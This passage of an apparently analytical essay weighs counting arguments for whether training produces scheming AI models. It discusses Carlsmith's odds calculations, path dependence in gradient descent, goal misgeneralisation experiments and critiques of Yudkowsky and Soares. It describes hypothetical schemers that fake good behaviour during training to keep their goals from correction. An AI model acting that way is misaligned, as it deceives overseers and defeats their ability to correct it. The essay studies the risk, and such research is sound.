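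Counting this way replaces the even draw with the weighted draw, and the addition example no longer counts against it. But it isn't obvious that the new count favours schemers. Take a capable model with a 50-bit goal slot, the size that Carlsmith uses for pointing at one of 2^50 concepts. Suppose one setting of the slot is the intended goal and all the others are goals that could motivate scheming. Schemers then have an advantage of about 2^50 to 1. But if scheming takes m extra bits of program, to work out when to behave well and when to stop, then only one random setting in 2^m includes them. The odds in favour of a schemer become

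2^(50 − m)

Schemers are 1,024 times as likely as models with the intended goal if m = 40, but only 1/1,024 as likely if m = 60. The number of possible goals matters, but a short piece of extra machinery can cancel its effect. Nobody knows the value of m for a real network, or whether 50 is close to the right figure for the goal.

Carlsmith treats such savings as negligible because 50 parameters are only one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. This comparison is right if a simpler goal helps by freeing parameters for other work. In a weighted draw, however, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2^50 regardless of the model's size. The size of the effect therefore depends on how simplicity matters in training, which Carlsmith leaves open.

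To apply this count to a real network, researchers would need to find the share of parameter settings that lead to scheming. They can estimate the volume around a single trained model, as Scherlis and Belrose did, but they can't yet list the other regions or tell which ones contain schemers. A count of short programs is a substitute for that measurement.

### Counting only capable models

Another reply is that the count should include only highly capable models. Almost no random network can make a long-term plan or keep up a deception, so counting all networks makes scheming look extremely unlikely. But almost no random network can hold a conversation either, and networks that can't are irrelevant to whether a highly capable AI would scheme.

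This removes part of m from the calculation. If honest and scheming models both need the ability to plan, that ability takes the same number of bits in each, and only the extra bits for using it deceptively count against schemers. A schemer still has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes more computation than honesty.

The restriction also limits the conclusion, which doesn't apply to systems too weak to scheme. Highly capable systems may also lack coherent long-term goals. Carlsmith assumes such goals, and says that scheming may require them to meet an unusually high standard. Forecasting for real AI systems therefore requires multiplying the result by the probability that this assumption holds.

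### Choosing a model or changing one

Another objection is that gradient descent repeatedly changes one model, and each change depends on what that model already does. This differs from choosing among finished models, even if some are more likely to be chosen than others.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that in standard reinforcement learning the model never receives its score. A separate program computes the score, and training uses it only to change the parameters, so there is no reason to assume the model wants it. The essay recommends thinking of reward as selection, and compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command without ever giving them a biscuit.

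That comparison corrects one mistake, but it can wrongly suggest that training compares many models, as a breeder compares many dogs. Gradient descent calculates how to change the one model it has. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for tidying a room and would get 100 for pressing a hidden button. The models that press the button score highest of all those the network could implement, so guess and check with a high enough threshold would accept only them. But if the robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each episode, there is a 99% chance that it never does so in 10,000 episodes. In that case, training reinforces tidying and has no data from which to reinforce pressing the button.

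Likewise, a very good model may have neighbours in parameter space that all score badly, in which case no series of small improvements leads to it. This objection applies to both the even draw and the weighted draw. It doesn't settle how a trained model will behave, because a model that training has shaped gradually can still do something unexpected in a new situation.

This kind of training now also starts from a pretrained language model, whose training data included text about rewards, tests and AI training, so reasoning about them could be present from the first episode. If such reasoning leads to high-scoring actions, training will reinforce it.

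### Whether the path matters

Two of Carlsmith's arguments for expecting scheming depend on the path of training, so the objection about gradual change doesn't refute them. In one, the model happens to develop a long-term goal that correlates with good performance. Once the model understands that it is in training, that goal gives it a reason to perform well, so training no longer corrects the goal. In the other, the model's goal still falls slightly short of earning the highest reward when the model comes to understand that it is in training, and gradient descent can most easily increase the reward by turning the model into a schemer.

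Carlsmith points out a gap in the second story. Gradient descent makes tiny changes that each have to improve the score, and a model that is one per cent of the way to scheming may not perform any better. Carlsmith doesn't think this rules the story out, since people once mistakenly thought that eyes couldn't evolve in small steps.

The number of scheming goals still matters in this story, because the more there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to the model. But the effect is small when the space of goals has many dimensions. If goals are scattered evenly through a space with d dimensions, having K times as many brings the nearest one closer by a factor of K^(1/d). With 2^50 times as many goals, the nearest is only 29% closer in 100 dimensions and 3% closer in 1,000. Early training could easily have a larger effect, because it has already moved the model towards goals that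 earn reward without scheming. Real goals are unlikely to be scattered evenly, so the calculation shows only that scheming goals can be very common without any of them being near the model.

How much the path of training matters in practice is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a different random start gives a different result, and whether it matters that training builds a model in small steps. McCoy and colleagues trained several copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some generalised very differently from others. This result is evidence about the first question but not the second, since independent random draws would also differ from one another.

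The best evidence that small steps don't matter comes from Mingard and colleagues, whose SGD runs mostly found the same functions as random sampling. Carlsmith considers this evidence weak. Other experiments suggest that small steps do matter. In Peleg and Hein's tests, rescaling the starting weights greatly affected SGD, though it doesn't change the labels that a random network gives. Tsilivis and colleagues' network learned a hidden parity only when training began with hints. The final task was the same either way, so a random draw that depended only on fitting that task could not explain the difference.

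The weighted draw is therefore a fair approximation for some small classifiers and a bad one where the gradient gives little guidance. Nobody has tested which of these cases is closer to how training shapes a large language model's goals. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters, and that this makes scheming more likely, because a model could develop a scheming goal early and keep it even though training would have favoured a different model overall.

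### Many ways to perform well in training

Gyges's essay on counting arguments is aimed mainly at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Gyges says their case treats building such an AI as drawing a mind at random from a vast space in which most minds are deadly. Creationists reason similarly when they calculate the odds of a protein assembling in one go and leave out the small steps by which it evolved.

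The passages that Gyges quotes support this only in part. Several are claims about what can exist, namely that the space of possible minds is large enough to contain an intelligent agent with almost any goal. Gyges mostly accepts this. Another is a warning that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that people find worthwhile, but it includes no claim that training produces such a function. The closest to the charge is the claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges takes "vanishingly unlikely" as a technical term that makes sense only for a random draw, but it is also ordinary English for a very small chance.

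In the online supplement to their book, quoted in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained to steer towards. They answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This is the claim about open behaviour. It covers only models that training could produce, rather than a draw over all minds, and neither the addition example nor Bertrand's paradox refutes it.

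Gyges is right, though, that "many ways" doesn't imply "vanishingly unlikely" without a reason to think that training doesn't favour the intended way. Gyges thinks training often does favour it, because developers train models on human data, start from earlier systems and study the results before going further. These are reasons to expect some behaviours more than others, regardless of the size of the space, but they don't guarantee the intended behaviour.

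Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Both "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, and training happened to produce the simpler rule. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have matched the new training levels, but the agent still learned the intended one.

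The repair worked because the new levels gave the two rules different scores. It could fail with a schemer, an AI that understands it is in training and wants to keep its goal. Such an AI will give the right answer in every new example, whatever its goal is, so more examples of the same kind can't separate it from an honest model. Whether training produces the schemer or the honest model then depends on which it favours for other reasons.

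For this reason Carlsmith suggests doing the corrective training early, before the model understands its situation, while a bad goal still leads to bad scores. One can then search for situations that expose long-term or power-seeking goals and train them away. It is hard to know when that period ends. A model that has learned to predict text already has most of the general knowledge it needs to understand its situation, so there may be little time left after pretraining.
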